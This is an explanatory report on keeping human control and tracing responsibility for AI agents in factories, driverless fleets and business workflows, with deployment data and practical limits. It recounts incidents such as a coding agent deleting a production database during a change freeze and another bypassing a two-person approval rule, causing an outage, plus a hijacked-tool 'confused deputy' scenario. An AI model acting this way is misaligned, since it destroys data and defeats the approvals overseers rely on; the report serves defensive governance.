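# AI agents in factories, transport and business workflows: keeping human control and tracing responsibility

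## What AI agents are, and what control and attribution mean

An AI agent is a system that takes a goal from a person, chooses its own steps and acts through tools, software or machines. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and handle purchasing, and a driverless car is also an agent. People have to keep control of an agent, which means being able to set what it may do, see what it does, and change or stop it in time. When an agent's work leads to harm, somebody also has to link the harm to its source, which is called attribution.

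There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s, when computer scientists adopted the word "agent", and show that leading AI companies still define it differently. OpenAI emphasizes completing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic emphasizes a language model directing its own process and tool use. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also reports no consensus, but identifies a common core of some independent planning, deciding and acting over several steps towards a goal set by a user. The definition above is limited to that core.

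The OECD article *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses "AI agent" for a single system and "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that split up a task and work on it for long periods with little supervision. This report calls both "AI agents" because both require people to keep control and trace responsibility. The report also uses "delegation chain" for the sequence of people and agents through which a task and the authority to do it pass.

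### Programs, advisers and agents

Stock control shows how agents differ from older software. A fixed program follows steps that a programmer wrote, such as ordering 300 crates of tomatoes whenever fewer than 200 remain. A trained model that only advises might forecast next month's sales, but a buyer decides what to order. An agent told to keep the warehouse stocked at the lowest cost looks up the counts, compares suppliers and places the orders. It may change its plan partway if a price goes up.

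The step from advising to acting matters a good deal in law. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that software which only analyses and presents information does not change who holds regulatory responsibility, because a human still makes the final decision. The paper concedes that people tend to end up approving the software's suggestions without scrutiny, so the distinction is less clear in practice. With an agent, a person chooses the goal and the agent chooses how to reach it, which the paper calls "solution autonomy". Nobody can check the steps beforehand because nobody has written them down.

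Most newer agents run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text. IMDA lists the parts around the model: standing instructions, a memory, tools, and protocols for communicating with tools and other agents. The model reads the goal, produces a plan, and then requests a tool, such as a database search or a payment service. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result. The model uses the result to choose its next step, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or some limit stops it. A tool can be another agent, and some agents create sub-agents for parts of a job.

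Two agents built on the same model can differ greatly in what they can do. IMDA distinguishes the range of actions open to an agent from its freedom to decide among them, using software engineering agents as an example. One version has more freedom because it can search and read any file without approval, though it cannot change anything. Another has a wider range of actions because it can browse the web and modify files, but a person must approve each step. Neither measure fully covers indirect effects. An agent that can only write to a spreadsheet can still cause a lorry to be sent out if the dispatch office works from that spreadsheet. A more useful measure is the agent's reach, meaning everything it can read, change or set in motion, directly or through other systems.

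Driverless vehicles also act autonomously, with more at stake per second, but they mostly run on purpose-built systems that only turn sensor readings into steering and braking. Reed and colleagues point out that regulation of such systems tends to centre on testing and certification before use. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for instance, provides for what amounts to a driving test for the vehicle. A language-model agent is a general-purpose technology that each firm adapts to its own work, so a test of one firm's purchasing agent reveals little about another firm's. Lessons about supervision can carry over between vehicles and software agents, but evidence about reliability mostly cannot.

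### What people can see, stop and undo

The best evidence on what control consists of comes from *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of failures between people and deployed agents. The paper opens with three examples. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist that it loved him and persisted for two hours while he tried to get plain search results. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company founder's production database during a freeze on changes. The same year, according to the paper, Amazon's coding agent Kiro set out to fix a bug using access it had inherited from an engineer, bypassed a rule that two people must approve production changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly thirteen hours.

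The journalist could close the window, but the founder learned of the deletion only after it was complete, and the people who lost the cloud service had never used the agent.

To see whether this pattern holds more widely, Wang and colleagues searched two public repositories of AI incidents, with 3,754 records between them, by product name, tag and title. They removed duplicates and screened the remaining 950 candidates against news reports, which left 695 incidents. They sorted the failures into 12 types and coded each incident as low autonomy, where a person took part in every contribution the agent made, or high autonomy, where the agent led and the person delegated, approved or watched. All 12 types appeared in both groups, but their form changed with autonomy. The high-autonomy incidents included harm to outsiders, actions that nobody could undo, and supervision that lapsed while the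 system still seemed to work. They conclude that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends critically on how an organisation sets up the agent, and not on the model alone.

That supports defining human control by what people can actually do at the moment of failure. It doesn't show how often control fails, because the repositories collect publicly reported problems and don't count uneventful use. The researchers also checked 280 of the records they had left out and found that 23 qualified, which suggests they missed about 230 in total. All 23 fitted the existing types, so the categories seem more reliable than the totals. The coding of autonomy is also coarse, because incident reports seldom record which approvals were in force.

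### The parties, and three senses of attribution

Five parties recur in this report. The developer builds the AI model or the agent. The integrator assembles machines, software and agents into a working installation. The deployer runs an agent in its own operations. The user gives the agent a task or works with what it produces. A bystander takes no part but can still suffer the consequences, like the people the Kiro outage cut off.

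One company can hold several of these roles, as when a bank builds an agent and then runs it. The labels also vary between texts. Reed and colleagues call the firm that adapts a model for a particular use the "deployer" and the firm that runs it the "user". In the EU's AI Act, the developer is the "provider" and the organisation that runs the system is the "deployer".

Attribution can mean finding which step caused an outcome, which person or organisation is accountable for it, or who is legally liable. People easily confuse these three senses. An invented example, based on a failure that IMDA describes, helps distinguish them. A wholesaler has 400 crates of tomatoes, but the model inside its purchasing agent outputs a made-up count of 40. The agent orders 360 more, and the surplus rots.

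- The step that caused the loss was the made-up count, which came from the developer's model.
- The wholesaler, as deployer, answers for the purchase, and it has named its head of purchasing as the person who must explain and correct it.
- The integrator is liable, because its contract promised a block on any order above 100 crates and it never installed one.

An investigator could fairly add the missing block as a second cause. The wholesaler could know that the model invented a number and still not know who has to explain the waste, and a court could not work out from either fact who pays. The cause is established from a technical record, the person who must explain it from the organisation's own decisions, and liability from contracts and statutes. Naming someone in advance settles much of the question of who must explain, although some argue that harms which nobody controlled or could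 foresee leave a "responsibility gap" in which it is unfair to blame anyone.

### How a factory and a fleet are layered

In a factory, business software processes orders and buys materials. Below it, scheduling software assigns jobs to machines and sets their times. Machine controllers then move the machines to carry out the schedule. Safety functions are separately tested parts of a machine that bring it to a safe state regardless of commands from the rest of the software.

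In a driverless fleet, each vehicle drives itself. If it cannot continue safely, it should reach a stable, stopped state called the minimal risk condition. Remote assistance staff respond to the vehicle's requests for help but do not steer it, and dispatch assigns trips and decides where vehicles go between them.

Agents are not new in industry. *Autonomous Agents in Control* (Legat, 2026) describes decades of research on them and treats language models as a second wave. Common standards, however, have been slow to arrive. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical and control equipment, has begun a series on industrial agents, IEC 63718, but in June 2026 only the part on fundamentals was an active project, and the others were still in preparation. A factory that connects a language-model agent to its scheduling software today therefore has no finished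 standard from that series to follow.

### Why both jobs get harder across systems

A single agent inside a single program is manageable to monitor. Monitoring gets harder when a task passes from business software into a supplier's system, or from dispatch into a vehicle. Official guidance gives three reasons: each system shows only its own part of the work, authority widens as it is passed along, and agents act faster than people can review their actions. Much of the support for these reasons so far consists of invented scenarios, so later sections test each one against incidents and measurements.

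*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the fullest account of how fragmented records make errors hard to trace. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with cyber security bodies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In one scenario, several agents with limited scopes share the work of approving a payment. One plans, another retrieves information, and another executes. The payment turns out wrong, and nobody can readily determine which component or design choice produced the error because the logs are in separate places. Tools make the source of an error harder to trace, since they may operate outside the boundary that the deployer monitors.

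Knowledge of the product is divided in much the same way. Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain in which the developer knows the model's limitations but not how customers will use it, while the firm that runs the system knows its own operations but may never hear of flaws that others found earlier. Some risks arise only when the components are combined, so there may be no one to warn of them.

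Better technical infrastructure could fix part of this. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities by AI researchers from many countries, reports that monitoring tools still work mainly within individual systems, but that standards for sharing records of agents' activity are emerging. It finds the most agreement on giving agents their own identity credentials. But compliance is uneven, and some popular agents ignore even robots.txt, the file listing the parts of a website that automated visitors should not access.

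Authority is a separate problem, because a complete record of an action does not make the action permissible. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's permissions to alter contracts and approve payments. Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for a trusted program that someone without authority gets to act on their behalf. The logs look legitimate because a legitimate agent took the actions. Authority is harder to check when agents create sub-agents because, as IMDA notes, today's systems for checking identity mostly assume one individual with fixed permissions.

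Employees and conventional programs also accumulate access they don't need, and the Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks. According to Wang and colleagues, the Kiro incident began with a human engineer's elevated access. But access that does little harm when held by an engineer who knows when to hold back becomes more dangerous when an agent holds it and chooses its own route to the goal. How much more dangerous is an empirical question that one outage doesn't settle.

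Unlike a chatbot, which waits for its user, an agent can work for hours or days. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* quotes Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and a chair of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, on this difference: "Having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight." An agent can take many consequential steps before anyone looks. IMDA warns that having a person approve every step becomes less effective over time, because approvers get tired of alerts and start to trust a system that has usually been right.

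Speed matters less when somebody can reverse the action. IMDA presents the automation company Dayos as a case study. Dayos lets an agent resolve about 60% of its internal IT tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the proposed fix before the agent carries it out. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and security changes.

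## Where agents already act, and how far they act alone

At the end of 2026, agents are most common in office software, especially in programming. They are still rare on factory floors, where the much-publicized humanoid robots are mostly in trials. Driverless taxis act more independently than agents in either place, because they carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

Deployment figures need some care because company announcements often blur the difference between production use and pilots. An agent is in production use if an organisation relies on it in everyday work, while a pilot is a limited trial to find out whether the organisation could. Performance figures for factories also need care, since most come from the companies that build or buy the machines.

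### Business software

IT support, where Dayos uses its agent, is part of the line of work where agents have spread furthest. In May and June 2026, the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people about AI in their organisations. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. Another 33% were piloting or experimenting with them. Among smaller organisations, the share scaling agents was 22%, almost unchanged from the year before.

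*Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, from the trade publication IDM, reports that 12% of all respondents are scaling agents in IT, the highest share for any department. Knowledge management (keeping a company's documents and know-how easy to find) follows at 11%, and software engineering at 10%. Manufacturing is last at 3%. These are shares of the whole sample, which includes banks and consultancies that have no factory, so the 3% understates how common agents are among manufacturers. According to Tinkoff and colleagues, companies in advanced manufacturing mostly use agents in production and in managing supplies and stock.

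A survey like this can't show how independently agents act, because its count of agents in wide use includes both those that reset passwords without being asked and those that draft replies for a person to approve. The share of respondents who said AI of any kind had some effect on operating profit stayed at 37%, which would be consistent with agents still doing a modest part of the work.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) addresses more directly how freely agents act, because it uses records of what they did. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined sessions of Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software. It also examined a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single requests to use a tool) from agents that its customers had built on Claude.

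Claude Code rarely ran alone for long. Anthropic measured each turn from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or a user interrupted it, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest turns grew quickly. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026, one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and that threshold has since fallen slightly.

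Running times don't show what an agent could do if people left it alone. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns against comparing this estimate directly with running times, since METR measures how long a task would take a person, not how long the model runs. It still concludes that users give agents less freedom than the models can handle. But the users' caution may be reasonable, because an even chance of success is low for work that nobody checks.

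Users loosen their control as they gain experience. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval for everything. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with 750 used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action beforehand to watching and stepping in.

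That is plausible, but part of the increase is mechanical, because someone who approves every step can redirect the agent at the next request and has little need to interrupt it. The reasons for interrupting also look fairly mundane. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruption rate is therefore evidence that people were paying some attention, but not that they would have caught a harmful action in time.

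Claude Code also stopped on its own, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. In about a third of those stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. These stops give people another chance to intervene, provided the agent stops at the right moments, which Anthropic says it cannot guarantee.

Outside Claude Code, software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls. Customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is about 8,000 actions in this sample. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones.

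Anthropic had Claude score each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. The most autonomous groups included routine jobs, such as checking that computer systems were running (8.0 for autonomy, 1.1 for risk) and sending meeting reminders (7.6 and 1.7). Fetching patients' medical records scored higher for risk, at 4.4, and lower for autonomy, at 3.2. Those scores suggest people supervise sensitive work more closely. But Claude gave autonomous cryptocurrency trading a risk score of only 2.2, which seems too low given how quickly such trades can lose money, and is some reason to doubt the scale.

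The records have other limits. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's staff could not read the underlying data to check Claude's sorting. The records of customers' agents show single tool calls but not whole tasks, and a person may have reviewed the results later without leaving any sign in the data. Programming tasks involve many calls in a row, which inflates their share. The figures also cover only one company's models, in late 2025 and early 2026. In a later Anthropic study, with data up to April 2026, the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. As coding agents spread, turns of 45 minutes may have become less exceptional than they were in January.

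### Code for factory machines

Some agents that affect factories are used only at an engineer's desk. Siemens, a German maker of industrial equipment and software, offers the Eigen Engineering Agent, which writes code for programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run machines. It also configures devices and builds the screens that operators use. Siemens says the agent divides a task into steps, carries them out, checks the output against the project's requirements, and repeats the process until the work is ready for review.

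The agent decides how to write the machine's logic, and an engineer decides whether to accept it. The code moves nothing until somebody loads it onto a controller, so there is time to check it first, whereas a driverless car acts too quickly for a person to review each decision. Mistakes that get through the review are dangerous because the machine repeats them every time it runs that part of the program. The agent's own checks may catch many errors, but they could also make the engineer less careful.

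It is hard to tell how many factories rely on the agent. In April 2026, Siemens said it had piloted the product with over 100 companies in 19 countries. In June, Siemens (2026) said more than 100 companies in 19 countries "are using" it, and named the same three customers. The companies may have moved from pilots to regular use, or Siemens may only have changed its wording. Siemens also claims that the agent completes work two to five times faster than manual methods, with "up to 80 percent higher solution quality". The announcement doesn't include how quality was measured, so the quality figure is weak evidence.

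According to Siemens, CASMT, a Chinese company that builds production lines for electric vehicles, used an agent to configure devices and generate code for an electromechanical braking line. The agent worked inside an engineering program, but its output was meant to control physical equipment. Engineers handled that output before it reached the equipment, and Siemens does not say what they had to correct.

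An agent could also act on the physical world more directly, by operating a machine with no person in between. Anthropic's records contain one possible example, a group of tool calls for moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories. Claude rated the group 4.8 for risk, among the highest scores it gave, but only 2.9 for autonomy, which suggests the agents were following explicit human instructions. Anthropic cannot tell whether any real containers moved, because some of the activity it records may be simulated.

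Siemens also sells software for fault diagnosis and maintenance, much of which serves more to advise staff than to act on its own. In May 2025, Siemens (2025) claimed that pilots of its maintenance assistant had cut the time spent on reactive maintenance (repairs after something breaks) by 25% on average. At its own plant in Bad Neustadt, a related product turns scattered production data into suggestions for staff. If staff then decide what to do, they keep about as much control as before.

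In June 2026 Siemens announced Intelligence Center X, software for running several agents alongside people in one system. The trade site Engineering Maintenance (2026) carried the announcement, which included a claim that customers resolve production issues 85% faster. Siemens describes the processes as "human-in-the-loop", but that can mean anything from a person approving each repair to someone reading a weekly summary.

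### Robots on the factory floor

A conventional industrial robot repeats movements an engineer programmed. Some newer robots use a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model, to interpret camera images and choose their own movements. If the model also takes instructions in ordinary words, engineers call it a vision-language-action model. People still choose the task, but these robots have some freedom in how they do it.

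Robots that run on foundation models are a tiny part of the total. Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, and installed over 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026). The announcement gives no figure for robots that run on foundation models, but even 5,000 would be only one in a thousand, and the best-known trials involve one or two robots at a time.

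In the longest of these trials, a humanoid robot from the Californian company Figure AI worked for ten months in 2025 at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, picking up sheet-metal parts and positioning them for welding. BMWBLOG's *BMW Deploys Humanoid Robots in Europe for the First Time* (2026) reports BMW's figures that the robot handled over 90,000 parts in roughly 1,250 operating hours and helped build more than 30,000 cars. That is about 72 parts an hour and three per car.

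The same account describes ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. Ten months of those would come to more than 2,000 hours, so the robot either stood idle much of the time or didn't always work full shifts. The totals are still decent evidence that it could repeat a narrow task for months in a working plant, but they are weaker evidence of autonomy because they don't show how often a person had to step in.

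BMW then moved on to its Leipzig plant with two of Hexagon's wheeled AEON humanoids. It plans to use them to make components and to assemble high-voltage batteries, a job for which employees wear cumbersome protective clothing. A report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, *BMW erprobt humanoide Roboter in Produktion* (2026), confirmed in June that the pilot phase had begun. BMWBLOG's *Inside BMW's Humanoid Robot Reveal* (2026) reported in March that BMW expected both robots to be working in production by the end of the year, but that plan isn't evidence of production use.

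AEON also shows how instructing robots is changing. According to BMWBLOG, twenty demonstrations are enough to train it to do a task on its own. That could make robots useful for jobs that are too varied to program by hand. But because nobody has written out the movements, an engineer can't check them line by line, as with controller code, and has to test the robot instead.

Siemens tested a different humanoid, from the British company Humanoid, at its electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany. The robot picked up containers, carried them and put them down for human workers. Siemens (2026) reports 60 container moves an hour, more than eight hours of uptime and a success rate above 90%. Humanoid's chief executive said the companies had "proven that humanoid robots are ready for real-world industrial deployment."

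The trial lasted two weeks, and people took over at a fixed handover point, according to another Siemens account. A post on Siemens's community site calls the trial a proof of concept and says the robot ran autonomously for more than 30 minutes continuously. That is much less than the eight hours of uptime might suggest, since a robot can be in operation all day even if people sometimes help it. A success rate of 90% would also mean about six dropped or missed containers an hour at the trial's pace, which might be tolerable with a colleague nearby but probably not on an unattended night shift.

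Another Siemens robot application at Erlangen was still "under development" in November 2026, according to Automation World's *Siemens Expands Automation Portfolio Toward AI-Powered, Autonomous Production*. The robot opens cartons of incoming goods and takes out reels of components, and a foundation model works out the steps from live camera images. Because the cartons vary, unpacking them is harder to program than moving standard containers, so a model that chooses its own steps would be useful.

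### Driverless fleets

Driverless taxis are well past the trial stage. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. It was the company's busiest month in the state so far. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) takes the total from the state regulator's data, which makes it more reliable than most figures from factories.

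The passenger chooses the destination, and the car makes all the driving decisions, including when to brake, change lanes or request help from remote assistance staff. Nobody could approve each decision individually, because many take a fraction of a second. If the car doesn't detect a problem, it won't request help with it. The car acts far more independently than Claude Code did in its median turn of 45 seconds, but its job is much narrower.

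Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their miles in California without a passenger, according to Hubbard. This uses energy and adds wear, but it also matters for control because nobody is on board to notice a problem and call for help. The car has to depend on its own sensors, remote staff and whoever happens to be in the street. Dispatch therefore strongly affects how much the cars drive empty.

Waymo's fleet is small for a service of this reach, but it may grow quickly. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, put it at roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026. He cites a report by the news outlet Semafor, based on unnamed people familiar with the plans, that Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. The company would also need more remote staff. If it hires them more slowly than it adds cars, each person will have more vehicles to look after.

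Waymo's competitors include Tesla, Amazon's Zoox and the Chinese company Baidu, while Aurora works on driverless lorries. Stumpf calls Waymo the clear leader in the United States. The number of rides without an employee in the car is a better measure of how far a fleet acts alone than the number of cars, because a car with an employee on board to take over is under much closer control.

### The three settings compared

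The speed and reversibility entries below are judgements based on how each kind of system works, because nobody has measured all three settings in the same way.

| Setting | How far agents act alone | How quickly harm can follow | What people can reverse | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | Agents write controller code for an engineer to review; robots in trials choose their own movements within a set task | At once with a robot; with faulty code, from the first run and on every cycle after it | Engineers can restore earlier code, but nobody can undo an injury or a ruined part | Automation engineers for code, staff on the floor for robots |
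| Driverless fleets | The car makes every driving decision during a ride and may ask for help | Within a second or so | Staff can cancel or redirect a trip, but nobody can undo a collision | Remote assistance and dispatch staff, who mostly respond to requests |
| Business software | Ranges from approval of every step to tens of minutes of unattended work | Within seconds, though people may not notice for days | Users can often restore files and settings, but rarely a sent email or a completed payment | The person who set the task, or a reviewer who checks some of the work later |

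## Mapping what an agent can reach, limiting it and planning how to stop it

Before an agent starts work, the deployer should find out what it could affect and decide how much of that to allow. A sensible order is to list the systems the agent can read from or write to, trace the effects on other systems and companies, grade each action, set limits, and plan how to stop the work.

A hypothetical pump manufacturer keeps about 600 steel brackets in stock and orders 100 a week from a supplier. Its AI purchasing agent can read the supplier's online portal, change the manufacturer's stock records and release orders. Each permission looks harmless alone because reading the portal changes nothing, a wrong stock count doesn't move any goods, and an order based on a correct count is routine.

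One morning a recall notice for 500 of the brackets appears in the portal. The notice is false, perhaps because a clerk typed the wrong batch number or because somebody broke into the portal. The agent reads it, marks 500 good brackets as unusable and, at 9:00, releases an order for 500 replacements. The supplier's scheduling software accepts the order, and at 9:20 a robot starts cutting steel. The haulier's dispatch software books a lorry to leave its depot at 13:00. The agent has stayed within its permissions, and nobody at any of the three companies has approved any of these steps.

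### Listing systems and following effects

The list should cover every permission the agent actually has, including any it inherits from an employee's account, as Amazon's Kiro did. For some agents, a list of tools shows very little of what they can reach. IMDA points out that a computer-use agent, which works through a screen and browser, can do anything a person could do there, so the deployer has to list the accounts open on that computer.

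IMDA recommends taint tracing, a security technique for tracking how untrusted data moves through a system. The portal is a good place to start because another company writes to it. Anything calculated from a portal entry is also untrusted, which in the example covers the stock count, the order quantity, the cutting job and the lorry booking.

The manufacturer can trace the data only through its own software, but it doesn't need to see the supplier's code. It can ask the supplier which orders start a machine without anyone looking at them first, and the supplier can find out by working backwards from the robot.

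A deployer can also shorten the chain. The pharmaceutical company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, by default confines agents built into a vendor's software to that vendor's own systems. MSD reasons that vendors test their agents within their own products but may not have tested actions that cross into others. This cautious default gives up some of the automation that makes a purchasing agent useful, and it doesn't remove every link. If an employee reads the false notice and types the number into the stock records, the same order may follow, though more slowly and with a better chance that someone questions it.

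A map of reach records what agents could change, not what they will probably do, so it is useful even if nobody can predict how several agents will behave together. IMDA says that the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially and that tests of single agents can miss behaviour that emerges from the group. A bigger problem for mapping is that maps go out of date. IMDA recommends a review when a model or tool changes, and a central register so that forgotten agents don't accumulate.

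### Grading each action

Dayos, the automation company whose agent resolves IT tickets, scored each type of ticket before the agent went live. According to IMDA, the company considered how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Whether review is realistic depends heavily on speed. An action may be easy to reverse only until another system acts on it, so the time available for review matters as much as the action itself.

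The grades below are judgements about the invented example.

| Action | Possible harm | What people can undo | Time before the next effect | Grade on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the recall notice | None directly | Nothing to undo | Seconds | Low |
| Mark 500 brackets as unusable | Good parts sit idle | Staff can correct the count | Seconds | Low |
| Release the order | €4,000, at €8 a bracket | The supplier can cancel whatever it hasn't cut | 20 minutes | Medium |
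| Cut the brackets | Wasted steel and machine time | Nobody can uncut a part | 36 seconds per bracket | High |
| Send the lorry | A wasted trip, or a collision on the way | Dispatch can recall it, but not recover the fuel or hours | Four hours after the order | Medium |

These grades are too low for the earlier actions, because a change to the stock records can start the robot. The deployer should give each action the grade of the worst effect it can set off without a person stepping in. But if it did this everywhere, nearly every action would get a high grade, and the grades would stop being useful. Requiring a person's confirmation between actions avoids this problem. If the supplier waits for confirmation before it cuts an unusually large order, a mistaken stock correction can no longer start that job by itself, and the manufacturer can reasonably lower the correction's grade.

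### Singapore's framework and China's Opinions

Two governments published schemes for this work in May 2026. Version 1.5 of Singapore's framework treats risk as a combination of impact and likelihood. The factors for impact include how much error the business process can tolerate, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can write as well as read, and whether its actions are reversible. An action is harder to reverse if it creates an obligation, such as a contract. Likelihood depends on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task and its exposure to outside data. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the May update added the use of third-party agents and the complexity of the whole system as factors.

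The purchasing agent does fairly well on the first set of factors, since brackets are cheap and the data isn't sensitive. It does worse on the second, because it acts on another company's data and its orders feed other automated systems. IMDA gives no scores or thresholds, so two careful deployers could grade this agent differently. IMDA's list of factors also omits speed, although the framework separately describes it as making every other risk worse.

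The framework also describes how several agents can fail together. They may interpret the same request differently or pursue conflicting goals, as when one agent offers refunds to settle complaints and another blocks them to protect revenue. Agents at different companies may also settle on higher prices without being instructed to collude. IMDA recommends that agents exchange messages in fixed formats instead of free text, to reduce the risk of unintended instructions passing between them. That would help if somebody hid a command in the recall notice, but a false number would still fit into a quantity field.

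On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies issued the Implementation Opinions on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full translation. The regulators want clear boundaries between decisions reserved for the user, decisions that need the user's authorization, and decisions an agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know about the agent's own decisions and the final say over them.

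Under this scheme, the manufacturer might let the agent read notices and count stock on its own, require authorization for any order above 200 brackets, and reserve the choice of supplier for its head of purchasing. But the Opinions contain no criteria for sorting decisions this way, so the manufacturer would have to write its own. The term "user" also fits badly when an agent's actions affect other companies. The supplier's production manager never uses the purchasing agent, but his robot cuts the steel it orders. This gap matters because the Opinions encourage companies to connect agents to industrial robots and production lines, and to develop them for transport dispatch.

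*Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026), a short note from the University of Hong Kong, calls China's approach top-down and Singapore's bottom-up, which is broadly right. The Chinese text sets out 19 areas of use that the government wants to promote, while IMDA revised its framework after feedback from over 60 companies and filled it with their case studies. The two are still compatible, since a deployer could use Singapore's factors to judge each action and China's classes to record who may decide on it.

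Neither scheme is binding in itself. Baker McKenzie describes Singapore's as guidance. The Chinese Opinions contain no effective date or penalties, although some summaries call them enforceable. Xinhua, the state news agency, calls them "implementation guidelines" in *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls the Opinions a policy document and states that China has no dedicated rules for agents yet. Its introduction, however, lists agents among the subjects of new Chinese rules, so the confusion over enforceability is understandable.

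Part of it may come from a passage in the Opinions about sensitive sectors, where regulators are to decide which uses are permissible and apply filing requirements, testing and product recalls. They must do this "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards", so the legal force must come from those other rules. China's existing laws on cybersecurity and personal data already apply to agents. A separate measure on human-like AI companions does make providers liable and took effect on 15 July 2026, as Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. That date does not apply to the Opinions.

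The Opinions may still matter in practice. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* cites Wang Xinrui, a Chinese lawyer, who sees the Opinions as rules for pilots and rollouts at public bodies, state-owned companies and large platforms. A state-owned factory would probably be unwise to ignore them. Binding rules may follow, since the regulators support mandatory standards in four fields, which include transport but not manufacturing.

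### Setting limits

A written instruction to the model is the weakest kind of limit, because the model may misinterpret or fail to follow it. IMDA recommends using access controls to make forbidden actions impossible and giving each agent only the tools and data its task requires. The purchasing software, not the agent, should therefore check every order and reject any that break the rules.

Terminal 3, a data company in Hong Kong, limits what its own payroll agent can do. According to IMDA, the head of human resources sets a ceiling for the total bank transfer before each monthly run, based on salaries plus a margin. Protected hardware checks each of the agent's actions and blocks anything outside the agreed scope. The ceiling works well because the company can closely predict the total. Purchasing varies more, so its ceilings have to be looser.

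Looser ceilings might not catch the false recall. If the agent may spend €5,000 a day, an order for €4,000 goes through. A rate limit of five orders an hour wouldn't stop it either, since the agent places only one. A better limit would be a total of 200 brackets a day, twice the usual weekly order. If the limit applied only to each order, the agent could get around it with five orders of 100. If several agents buy brackets, they should share one limit.

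Dividing the permissions between two agents, with one updating the stock records and the other placing orders, reduces what an attacker gains by taking over one of them. IMDA lists narrower permissions as an advantage of using several agents. But if the ordering agent acts on the other agent's stock count without checking it, the false notice still leads to an order.

Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts think catastrophic scenarios about agents are sometimes overstated, because people can impose hard limits such as credit ceilings, access permissions and shutdown mechanisms. The example partly supports this view. A €5,000 ceiling caps the manufacturer's daily spending, but it doesn't limit the supplier's or the haulier's losses, and no spending limit covers injuries.

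An automatic cut-out halts the agent without waiting for a person to notice a problem. Cyber Sierra, a compliance software company, uses one in an agent that fills in security questionnaires. IMDA reports that the system ends the run if the agent's answer hasn't passed two quality checks within three attempts. The pump manufacturer could halt ordering whenever the recorded stock of a part falls by more than half within an hour. The false notice cuts the count from 600 to 100, so this rule would stop the agent before it ordered anything. A genuine recall would also halt ordering, but a buyer could confirm the recall by phone.

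If the buyer doesn't answer, IMDA advises denying the action by default. That is sensible for an order, which can wait, but less so for a moving machine or vehicle, because withholding the next command could leave it somewhere dangerous. Those systems need a stop that brings them to a safe state, such as a driverless vehicle's minimal risk condition.

Staged execution delays the irreversible part of a job. The supplier could hold each large order as a reservation for 30 minutes, then cut 20 brackets and wait for confirmation before cutting the rest. Cutting the first 20 takes 12 minutes, and a mistake caught then wastes €160 of brackets instead of €4,000. A delay of under an hour hardly matters for parts the manufacturer orders weekly, though it might for an urgent repair.

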